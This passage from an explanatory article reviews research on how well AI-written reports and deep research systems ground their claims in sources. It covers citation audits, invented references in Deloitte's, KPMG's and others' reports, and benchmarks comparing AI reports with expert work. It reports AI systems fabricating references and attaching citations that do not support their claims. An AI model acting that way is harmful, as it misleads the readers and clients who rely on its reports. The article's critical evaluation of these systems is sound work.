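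| The better supported of two such summaries, after an agent checked them against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Ordinary summaries therefore changed the judgement more than four times as often as rereading did. The summaries were fluent and mostly plausible, but they tended to lose context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. A summary might keep a 12% rise in revenue, for example, but drop the remark that a single contract accounted for most of it. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement was restored in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16 to 19%.

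A changed judgement isn't always worse, because the verdict on the full document may be wrong. In a commercial forecasting product, the checked summaries predicted share returns slightly better than the full documents did, while ordinary summaries did worse. Lee and colleagues used fairly small models as judges, not human investors, and did not test summaries written by people. People lose caveats too, for example in a minister's one-page brief, though the brief's author is usually available for questions.

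### Does this prove that models cannot judge?

Some researchers go further and argue that models never judge evidence, but only produce text that resembles judgement. They rely most on an experiment by Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), reported in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, in which six models classified 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepages. The team compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, whose reviewers follow written criteria.

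The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but the two harshest models also rejected about a third of the reliable ones. They wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites. When the models received only a site's address, Google's Gemini still scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. Much of its verdict evidently came from what it had learned about the outlet in training. Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

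The researcher Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes seven differences between human and machine judgement, including differences in experience of the world, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own uncertainty.

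The experiment's comparison with people doesn't fit this argument well. Fifty non-experts and a set of Gemini agents followed the same procedure on Italian news sites. They chose and ranked criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but did poorly on the reliable ones, and a rater who rejected every site would also have identified all the unreliable ones. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people gave more weight to tone and writing style, so the people seem more likely than the agents to have judged by surface features.

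Using an outlet's reputation is also a normal part of judgement. Quattrociocchi's article lists expectations about a source's history among the things people sensibly consider. The evidence about how the models reached their verdicts is indirect, since it comes largely from keywords the models themselves supplied.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it. They argue that it sets a human who has colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model without its search tools, its users or the organisation that deploys it. People reason badly too, and they are often reliable only because records, reviewers and rival researchers catch their mistakes. This is a good objection, and it fits the Canadian intelligence forecasts, which colleagues and a manager had reviewed before anyone scored them, but the warning still applies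 to a report that nobody reviews.

The study does support the narrower claim that models, at least those of its time, can give a credible verdict on a source without reading it. Such a verdict would fall short of the tradecraft standard on sources, which requires reasons specific to that source.

### Where a checker rejects unsupported steps

Mathematics is the clearest evidence that models can do more than imitate the look of reasoning, because a proof that only looks right fails when it is checked. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language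 in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In Lean, each step of a proof must follow by a permitted rule from the axioms or from something already proved. This addresses every weakness described above. A model may recall a theorem from training, but the theorem still needs a proof. Persuasive wording has no effect, and the check fails if a step is missing. Lean enforces the instruction to support each statement, which a model can ignore when it is only part of a prompt. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

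Researchers disagree about what such successes reveal. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes much of the progress in mathematics and coding to easily verified results, which give clear signals for training. He thinks the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI compares the process to human reasoning and points out that in May 2026 the company's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question, without the proof checker Lean. So a model can produce a rigorous argument without such a checker, although mathematicians could still go through the argument line by line.

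The reasoning a model writes before it answers is a poor substitute for such a check. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of openly available models in which 30 to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This hardly matters for a proof, because readers can check the proof itself. Readers of an analysis often have little except the stated reasons to judge it by, and those reasons may not be what produced the conclusion.

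Software can check parts of an analysis, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited document, a link opens or a column of figures adds up. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, though often too late for the decision it was meant to inform. But most of the evidence for an analysis lies outside the text, so an analysis, unlike a proof, can't be fully tested from the text alone.

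The proofs therefore show that models can sustain very long, rigorous arguments, so they aren't limited to producing the form of an analysis. The proofs don't show that models will be equally careful when nothing rejects an unsupported step. In a field without a checker, the closest substitute is a record of the work that someone else can inspect. For Norland, that record would include the searches for farm deliveries that found nothing.

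## Do the sources support what AI reports say?

Readers can check the claims in an analysis against the pages it cites, even though they can't formally verify the analysis as a whole. Researchers have checked tens of thousands of AI-written claims this way, usually using an LLM as the judge. Their results range from excellent to very poor, partly because the systems differ and the researchers count in different ways.

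### Checking one claim at a time

The checker first splits the report into single claims, because one sentence can hold several. "Norland's six depots are full, up from a third full a year earlier" makes two claims, and a source may support only one of them. The checker then opens the page cited for each claim and compares the two. Suppose an AI report on Norland makes five claims:

| Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
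|---|---|---|
| All six depots are full | The cited page has photographs of six full depots | Supported |
| They were a third full a year earlier | The cited page gives the level only as "less than half" | Partly supported |
| No diesel has reached the farms | The cited page is about spring planting and has nothing on diesel | Unsupported |
| Norland has signed a contract for rail deliveries in May | The cited page is behind a paywall | Unverifiable |
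| Norland last closed its border in 1998 | The report gives no source | No citation |

One of the five claims has full support, so a strict checker would score the report at 20%, while one who accepts partial support would score it at 40%. Excluding the two claims that have no readable source raises these scores to 33% and 67%. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) keeps every claim in the denominator because a system could otherwise improve its score by citing pages that nobody can open. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers, defines both a strict and a lenient rate.

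*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to open biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but only 37% fully supported the claim they were cited for. Another 47% supported part of it, and the remaining 16% were the wrong paper. The LLM judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partly supported claims may be fully supported in the full text.

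A low support rate means that readers can't rely on a report's citations, but the unsupported claims may still be true. When OpenAI checked answers from ordinary ChatGPT use with browsing on, 4.5% of claims from the reasoning version of GPT-5 were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), checkers fully verified fewer than half of the claims but refuted under 2%.

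LLM judges also make mistakes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, the automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of the sentences checked. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too, and a third person settled their disputes. Small differences between systems in such audits therefore probably mean little.

### What audits of deep research systems found

The most detailed early audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested nine public search and research systems with 303 questions. Just over half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the rest. The results date from 27 August 2025, so the systems tested are now more than a year old.

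Their judge compared every statement with every source the system listed, including sources it hadn't cited for that statement. This separates statements with no support in any listed source from statements with a misplaced citation. In the paper's miniature example, an answer has six relevant statements and seven citations. Only one statement lacks support, but three citations point to a source that doesn't support the statement it's cited for.

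| Deep research system, August 2025 | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations whose source supported the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did far better than the others, but the judge was GPT-5 by default, and LLM judges can favour their own model's writing. The worst figures are questionable. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge had excluded as irrelevant. The paper also reports Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text.

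Other tests of 2025 systems gave better, or at least different, results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reviews medical trials, including one in which five systems wrote a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's system were identifiable, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy. Roughly half of the references from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity had made-up authors or titles.

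Most audits skip sentences that carry no citation, so a writer can avoid being checked by citing less. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces each uncited sentence back to the earlier ones it depends on. If a report cites a source for the claim that Norland's depots are full and then adds "This is enough fuel for six months", the judge checks the second sentence against the first one's source.

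DEER has 50 expert-level tasks and reports its checks as scores out of 10, not support rates. On information integrity, one of two scores based on checking claims against sources, OpenAI's deep research system got 7.1 and four others got between 6.0 and 6.6. Models without web search scored below 2.5, so most of the grounding came from searching.

Searching didn't improve the analysis, however. The five deep research systems scored between 4.6 and 5.4 for analytical soundness, while GPT-5 with reasoning but no search scored 6.2. The deep research systems all scored above 7 for format and style. This pattern fits the critics' charge that AI reports are better presented than reasoned, although scores on different criteria may not be comparable.

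*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the consultancy PwC, measures the same gap more cleanly. The researchers gave 14 models a search agent and checked whether each citation in the resulting reports had a working link, led to a page on the right topic, and supported the specific facts. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who only clicks a few links and skims the pages would therefore often miss unsupported claims.

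Allowing the models to search more reduced the share of their citations that supported the facts. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), 79% of GPT-5.4's citations did so, but with a limit of 150, only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models become worse at matching facts to the pages they came from as the number of sources grows. Their scoring may also have contributed to the fall, because their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A report that combines several pages in one paragraph could therefore lose marks for sentences that the last source was never meant to cover.

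A claim can also fail a check without being invented. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced errors through the agents in Nvidia's open-source AI-Q system and found that 85% of the errors in final reports arose with the agent that writes them. About 31% of that agent's errors were inventions. In the rest, the claim came from material the agent had received, but a citation was missing or incomplete, or the material had no citation to pass on. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, but when AI-Q summarised several together, 62% of the sentences sampled contained mistakes. Telling the writing agent to avoid uncited material and giving it extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

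### Systems of late 2026

The most recent broad comparison is Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, published in November. They collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. For evidence, which covers both the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims, the scores out of 100 were:

| System | Evidence score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86 |
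| LongCat-DeepResearch | 84 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 77 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 70 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 61 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 40 |

The scores combine marks against a rubric with comparisons between reports, and the judge checked only claims that seemed important enough to affect its verdict, so GPT-6's score of 86 doesn't mean that 86% of its claims have support. The judge also agreed with human graders less often about evidence (59% of the report pairs) than about any other quality. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, the company behind LongCat. Even so, the 46-point gap between the best and worst systems is too large to blame on a noisy judge, so no single conclusion about how well sources support the claims applies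 to all AI reports.

A narrower test shows that current models can still misdescribe a source even when they have been given the right one. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines how models describe earlier work on a research question. Six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, received relevant papers. In 38 cases they described one of these papers as a near match for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those descriptions. The sample is small, and the true rate of wrong descriptions could be anywhere from 38% up. When the systems checked their own descriptions, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones, so they could have avoided most of these errors by running the check before answering.

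These audits can't show whether grounding improved between 2025 and 2026, because no two count in the same way. They also don't include human writers, but medical journals allow a rough comparison. About 17% of cited claims in those journals misreport their source. The best AI results are similar, with failure rates between 6% and 23%, but many of the others are much worse.

### Invented references in consultants' reports

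In October 2025, the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars (about 290,000 US dollars) for a government report on welfare. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, the report cited academic papers that didn't exist and attributed a quote to a Federal Court judgment that didn't contain it. The corrected version omitted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes.

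Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had noticed the errors when cross-checking the citations. The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original hadn't mentioned, BusinessNow.mt reported. Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, according to Fortune (2025). If Deloitte is right, the deleted references never supported the findings.

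The following month, Fortune reported that Deloitte had also delivered fabricated research in a million-dollar report for a government in Canada. More cases came to light in 2026:

- **KPMG** withdrew a report on AI agents in June, after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others denied its claims about how they used AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The report was eight months old by then.
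- **PwC** had published marketing reports containing AI hallucinations, The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) revealed in July, two months after PwC's own researchers published *Cited but Not Verified*.
- **Accenture** faces an accusation that a major research paper contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies, reported by Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, in November.

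Only the two Deloitte reports were clearly paid work for a client. PwC's reports were meant to attract business, and a firm may review such material less carefully. But all four companies sell expert judgement, and they still published faulty references that anyone could have looked up. A human name on a report is therefore little protection unless someone checks the sources.

The cases can't show how common the problem is, because the press doesn't report on consultancy reports whose references all exist. They also over-represent invented papers, which are easy to find by searching for the title. Finding a real paper that doesn't support the claim requires reading it, and the audits suggest that this error is now much more common than invention. Estimating a rate would require checking every reference in a random sample of consultants' reports, then doing the same for reports written before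 language models existed.

Controlled tests can measure how often models invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for references and searched for each title. Overall, 55% of responses gave a title that the search couldn't find. Some models released in 2026 did much better, with 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the rate was 40.2% for Grok 4.3 and 71.4% for Mistral Small. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower rate than any of these, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. About 21% of the references it did give were fabricated, so it had become more cautious without becoming more accurate, though a refusal is still much better for a reader than an invented paper.

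### When the sources lack the evidence

A report can follow its sources faithfully and still be poor if the sources are poor. The best example is a study of situation reports, the dated bulletins that aid agencies issue during a disaster to tell each other what is needed and who is doing what. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 professional reports, mainly from United Nations agencies and the Red Cross, with 261 written by two DeepSeek models. The reports covered three tropical cyclones, an earthquake and a flood between 2017 and 2019. The models wrote each report from a sample of up to 400 English-language tweets posted on one day of the disaster.

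Kumar first defined a complete report. A model listed the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019. Software grouped the results, and Kumar merged the most frequent groups into 15 categories, or slots, such as casualties, funding, access constraints and sourcing. An LLM judge then gave each report 1 point for each slot it covered, half a point for partial coverage and 0 for none. The completeness score is the average over the slots.

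On Cyclone Idai, with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, the best AI arrangement scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821. That difference is far too small to mean anything, and the other three judges all scored the professionals higher. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, the professionals led by 0.845 to 0.819. The judges also received only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and more than half of the professional reports on Idai were longer. When Kumar had Gemini rescore 12 long reports from three of the disasters using the full text, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the AI's lead on Idai.

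The score mostly measures whether a report covers the expected topics, so the near-tie is less impressive than it seems. The best AI arrangement had received the list of 15 slots and used them as headings. Kumar checked whether empty headings explained its score, but removing credit for them lowered it only to 0.824. The reports did have something written under each heading, but there were problems with what they said.

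Kumar extracted the numbers from each AI report and looked for them in the official reports from the same day. For the three disasters with enough data, the AI reports reproduced 11.0% of the official figures for Cyclone Idai, 5.4% for Hurricane Irma and 8.9% for Hurricane Maria. The share was higher for deaths, injuries and missing people, but still only between 12.5% and 52%.

The models generally hadn't made their numbers up. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in the AI reports appeared in that day's tweets, and when Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, 24 were genuine. Only 14% to 20% of the official figures matched a number anywhere in the day's tweets, and even that is too high, because 21 of the 25 matches Kumar checked were coincidences. (A "12" might count deaths in one text and lorries in another.) The check also showed that 5 of 50 figures the software had marked as absent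 were in the tweets.

The study therefore measures access to evidence at least as much as it measures reasoning. Aid agencies have their own staff, surveys and government contacts, and no model could have worked out their figures from the tweets. By the definition of grounding used here, the AI reports did well on numbers. They failed on evidential rigour, because a tidy report with 15 headings would lead a reader to think it rested on more than a sample of tweets.

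The AI reports also left out details that would have warned the reader. One slot covers when a report was issued, by whom, and where it belongs in a series. The professionals covered it better in all 12 comparisons (four judges for Idai and two for each of the other disasters), by between 0.20 and 0.46 points. Some of this gap was inevitable, because a collection of tweets has no issuing organisation. Other gaps varied by disaster. One judge found the AI reports much weaker on displaced people for Idai, but that gap nearly vanished for Maria and reversed slightly for Irma, so anyone studying only Idai would have mistaken it for a general weakness.

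Common automatic metrics were no help in picking out the more complete AI reports. Kumar tried three:

- **ROUGE-L**, which measures the overlap in wording with a professional report, had no reliable relationship with completeness.
- **BERTScore**, which compares meaning instead of exact words, gave lower marks to more complete reports on all three main disasters, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47. This was partly because it penalised length.
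- **An LLM judge** asked to rate usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility tended to favour more complete reports on Idai and less complete ones on Irma and Maria, though none of these relationships was statistically reliable.

This matters in practice because a 2026 competition for AI situation reports ranks entries partly by BERTScore. But an LLM judges completeness by the topics covered, so the result doesn't show which metric, if any, would detect missing evidence. Kumar recommends checking figures against the official record and publishing how much of that record the model's input contained. Separating the effects of reasoning from those of access to data would require another experiment, in which aid workers write from the same tweets or the models receive the agencies' data.

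## Do AI reports find and weigh the evidence that an expert would?

The AI situation reports on Cyclone Idai left out most of the official figures because those figures were not in the tweets the reports were based on. A deep research system can search the whole web, so it is more likely to find the evidence it needs, but checking its citations won't reveal what it missed. An AI report on Norland could cite every source accurately and never mention that the government closed the border the last time its depots were full. To catch an omission like this, a checker needs a list of what the report should contain, which researchers often take from an expert's work on the same question.

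### An expert's article as the answer key

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 132 open-access articles by experts for *DeepResearch Bench II*, on topics ranging from how many shares make a diversified portfolio to how birds sense magnetic fields. Such articles typically take weeks or months to write, and reviewers and editors check them before publication.

A language model turned each article into a research task and a list of yes-or-no requirements. The researchers then graded the article against its own list. If the article met less than 90% of the requirements on facts or on analysis, the model had to start again. Annotators removed illogical and redundant requirements, and experts in each field spent more than 400 hours reviewing the rest, or about three hours per task. This left 9,430 requirements in three groups. The table gives an invented example from each group for Norland and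 the results for the leading system, OpenAI's Deep Research with its o3 model.

| Group | Example for Norland | Average number per task | Share the o3 system met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information recall | States that Norland's six depots were full on 3 February | 52.9 | 40.0% |
| Analysis | Explains that the contract for rail deliveries in May makes a closure less likely | 12.8 | 49.9% |
| Presentation | Shows the tank levels in a table | 5.7 | 89.2% |

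Each requirement on facts or analysis must contain the finding itself. "Gives reasons for the stockpiling" would be too vague, because a report could meet it with a wrong reason. This makes the test stricter than Kumar's completeness score, which gave credit for covering a topic.

Li and colleagues tested eight systems that were available in November 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The prompt told each system not to use the source article, and a requirement earned no credit if the report cited the article anyway. A model could still have drawn on the article from its training data, so the scores may be slightly too high.

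No system met half of the requirements. o3 met 45.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 44.6% and the weakest, Alibaba's Tongyi, 29.9%. All eight scored much higher on presentation (75% to 92%) than on recall (23% to 40%), the pattern that critics of AI analysis describe.

The o3 system's total is lower than its three group scores might suggest, since their simple average is about 60%. But every requirement counts equally, and about 74% of them concern recall, 18% analysis and 8% presentation. The total is therefore roughly:

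(0.74 × 40) + (0.18 × 50) + (0.08 × 89) ≈ 46

The published figure is slightly lower because Li and colleagues scored each task separately and then averaged the scores. On a typical task, the system met about 21 of 53 requirements for recall, 6 of 13 for analysis and 5 of 6 for presentation. Perfect presentation would have raised its total by less than one point, perfect analysis by about nine and perfect recall by almost 45. The headline score therefore mostly measures how many of the article's facts the system found, and only to a small extent how well it reasoned about them.

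### How much of the gap have later systems closed?

The most useful later scores are in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, September 2026). The paper also includes new scores for the o3 system's reports from the same judge, GPT-5.5, so a change of judge doesn't affect the comparison.

| Deep research system | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
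| OpenAI (o3), tested in 2025 | 38.1% | 46.4% | 83.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 41.8% | 51.3% | 84.8% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.0% | 52.3% | 87.0% | 47.2% |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 44.4% | 51.2% | 81.0% | 48.2% |
| LongCat | 46.4% | 60.7% | 83.1% | 51.4% |

The o3 system missed 57% of the requirements. The later systems, Claude and LongCat, missed 52% and 49%, which is only about 9% to 15% fewer than o3 missed. ChatGPT's research product has since moved to GPT-6, which may do better.

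LongCat's lead is weak evidence, because Meituan graded its own system and had tested design choices on some of the same questions. Comparing two setups of an earlier LongCat model is more informative. The model scored 33.1% when it did its research in one continuous run and then wrote the report, and 48.7% when separate agents planned the report, researched its sections in parallel and edited the result. Switching to the newer model added less than 3 points. The earlier model was therefore capable of much of what it missed in the simpler setup. However, the two setups had different computing budgets, so some of the gain may have come from more searching rather than better organisation.

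Other published scores are higher. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard for the 130-task *DeepResearch Bench II* is 56.1%, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 61.95% for their system, DuMate. These figures don't belong in the table because a different judge can change a score substantially. In *DRACO* (2026), a test from the search company Perplexity, the leading system scored from 50% to 76% depending on which model did the grading. A high score for coverage also doesn't guarantee well-supported claims. DuMate's research product came seventh of nine for evidence in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, although they may have tested a different version.

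A test with another kind of answer key suggests similarly modest progress. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 144 research questions from networks of linked Wikipedia articles. For each link, a report must explain how two things are related. The score combines how many of the main directions a report covers (breadth) with how far it follows each one (depth). Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 57.0%, compared with 49.5% for the o3 system.

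### What do the reports leave out?

The LongCat team followed one report, on artificial intelligence in portfolio management, from plan to final text. An agent reviewing the plan found that it lacked "Deep Portfolio Theory", a method that learns directly from data how to divide up an investment. Another agent added it, and the final report discussed it. But the report still missed required material on Treynor, an economist who helped develop the classical theory of asset prices, and on CPPI, a rule for moving money between risky and safe assets. These gaps could be serious for someone choosing an investment method, but they hardly matter to a reader who wants to know what AI has changed.

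DeepResearch Bench II can't distinguish between these readers, because it counts every requirement equally. Li and colleagues used a model to draft the requirements and gave it a sample task about the museum scholar Peter van Mensch. More than half of the sample's recall requirements are single entries in his bibliography, including a 1987 paper called "Museologists in a train to Helsinki". Omitting that paper would lower the score as much as omitting one of the changes in museums that he is known for describing. The sample task did ask for a complete list of major works, and in the real tasks experts checked that the required facts were essential or at least useful. But counting every requirement equally still rewards thoroughness more than judgment about what matters.

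DRACO gives important requirements more weight. Its 100 tasks began as requests from Perplexity's users. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the criteria, which average 39 per task. Some criteria deduct points, up to 500 for dangerous medical advice. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the best system scored 90% for presentation but only 68% for factual accuracy and 66% for breadth and depth of analysis. Because the criteria are weighted, counting trivial facts doesn't fully explain this gap between presentation and content. The best system was Perplexity's own, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over competitors.

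Longer reports were not necessarily more complete. The o3 system produced about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task and scored 51% for breadth and depth, while Claude Opus 4.6 with web search produced about 8,000 and scored 57%. A customer who takes length as a sign of thoroughness could choose the less complete report.

Reports are also more likely to omit things that the customer needed but didn't request. Suppose a customer asks whether Norland will close its border before June. The explicit requirement is an answer with a probability. An experienced analyst would probably add how often Norland has closed the border before, because the probability means little without it. ResearchRubrics, a 2025 test with 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria written by experts, scores explicit and implicit requirements separately. The LongCat team's results were:

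| Deep research system | Explicit requirements | Implicit requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 70% |
| Claude | 80% | 71% |
| LongCat | 87% | 80% |

This weakness matters in delegated work, where customers often don't know enough about a subject to list everything they need. Describing the customer in the prompt may help a little. LiveResearchBench, another test of research reports, specifies a target audience, but Li and colleagues doubt that a sentence or two describes readers well enough. An experienced professor may need background on an unfamiliar topic, and an undergraduate doesn't need every concept explained. A human analyst who has worked with the same customer for years would have a large advantage, though none of these tests measures it.

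### Does the reasoning hold together?

A report can contain every expected fact and still fail to justify its conclusion. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the reasoning in AI reports separately from their factual accuracy. It checks whether a reader can follow the overall argument, understand each step and see how the evidence supports the conclusions. Its criteria for support, which overlap with Directive 203, require a major claim to have relevant evidence, suitable qualifications and a warrant, the reason the evidence supports the claim. In the Norland example, the warrant is the assumption that Norland fills its depots only when it expects to lose imports.

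Zhao and colleagues had three trained annotators choose the better-reasoned report in each pair of AI reports. They also trained a judge model to make the same choice and used it to compare reports by 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

"Thinking" versions of models, which reason for longer before writing, did not consistently produce more logical reports than the ordinary versions and sometimes did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can introduce repetition and side issues that obscure the main argument, but this is a guess. Their judge model agreed with the annotators on only 73% to 75% of comparisons, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the extra time.

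Reports that often lost these comparisons tended to have one of three faults:

- They made claims that were each plausible but could not all be true.
- They moved smoothly from one point to the next without showing how the points were connected.
- They named a cause without explaining how it produced the effect.

A reader could miss any of these faults by taking one paragraph at a time, since each paragraph may seem reasonable.

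People write this way too, and Zhao and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their results don't show that experts reason better. The results also suggest that it is hard to agree on what good reasoning looks like. Pairs of annotators agreed on the better report 70% of the time without guidance, and 82% of the time with a checklist written for the two reports in question. Graders comparing AI reports with those of human analysts would need similar guidance, or differences in their tastes could hide a real difference in quality.

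### Would a second expert do any better?

Li and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial gap between AI systems and human experts, although no expert took their test. The only human work they graded was the source article, using a list of requirements drawn from that same article. They accepted the list only if the article scored high on it, so the score can't measure human performance.

The instructions for drafting the requirements describe the system's goal as producing content "as similar as possible to the human article", with similar conclusions. A report that reached a different conclusion would therefore lose marks, even if it had found better evidence.

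How much this matters depends on how many of the same facts experts would include. Suppose two experts each write a report on Norland containing 50 facts, and 25 of those facts appear in both. Each expert would recall 50% of the other's facts, so a system that scored 46% would do almost as well as an expert. If the experts shared 45 facts, each would recall 90%, and the same system would be far behind. Li and colleagues did not measure this overlap, so their results fit either case.

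Research on human analysts gives some reason to expect limited overlap. The teams that studied red cards in football analysed the same data in many different ways. People writing a review have even more freedom, because they also choose which sources to read. However, experts may agree more about which facts are essential to a report than about how to analyse data.

Scores also depend partly on who or what writes the answer key and how difficult the makers choose to make the test. Claude Opus 4.8 had selected the Wikipedia links for DRBench Pro. When Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the test for ten cases, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 57% to 40%, and the three other systems they checked lost between 12 and 18 points. Cases in the full test have about 300 requirements on average, and few human experts would include that many specific relationships in a report.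 Perplexity deliberately adjusted the difficulty of DRACO. If its own system scored above 90% on a task, the experts had to revise the task or its criteria, which happened to about 45% of tasks.

The missing evidence can still matter. Experts reviewed the requirements in DeepResearch Bench II, and the earlier LongCat model met many more of them once its developers organised the research better. So at least some of its omissions were failures to find available evidence, not just differences of opinion about what to include. The tests are also useful for comparing systems under the same judge, but they can't show how an AI report would compare with one from another expert who started with the same question.

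A fair human baseline would come from experts who had not written or read the source article. They would answer the same question using the public web, without access to that article, and the same judge would grade their reports without knowing who wrote them. The time limit should reflect how customers use analysts. One working day would be realistic for an urgent request, while several weeks would match the effort behind the source article. If three experts each spent eight hours on each of 20 tasks, the baseline would take 480 hours, not much more than Li and colleagues' experts spent reviewing the requirements.

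The answer key should also draw on more than one expert. Researchers could give the most weight to findings that several experts included independently, and have a separate panel credit sound findings that are not in the key. A report would then lose far more points for omitting something that nearly every expert considered essential than for omitting one expert's favourite example.

An easier check would use two reviews that Li and colleagues already have, both about metals for the tiny wires inside computer chips but written by different teams. Grading each review against the requirements from the other would give a rough idea of how much two experts overlap. It would probably underestimate the overlap, because each list of requirements follows the scope of its own article.

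## How does AI work compare with professional work when experts judge both?

In GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI published in September 2025, models and professionals answer the same requests, and professionals grade the work without knowing who produced it. The graders now usually rate the model's work at least as highly as the human professional's. But when Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on its own staff's tasks in October and November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. The two results are compatible because the tests use different tasks and define success differently.

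### Blind comparisons with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals based on their own work. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and came from 44 occupations, including law, financial analysis and nursing. Each task has a request, usually with some files, and the professional's finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, which take a professional about seven hours each on average.

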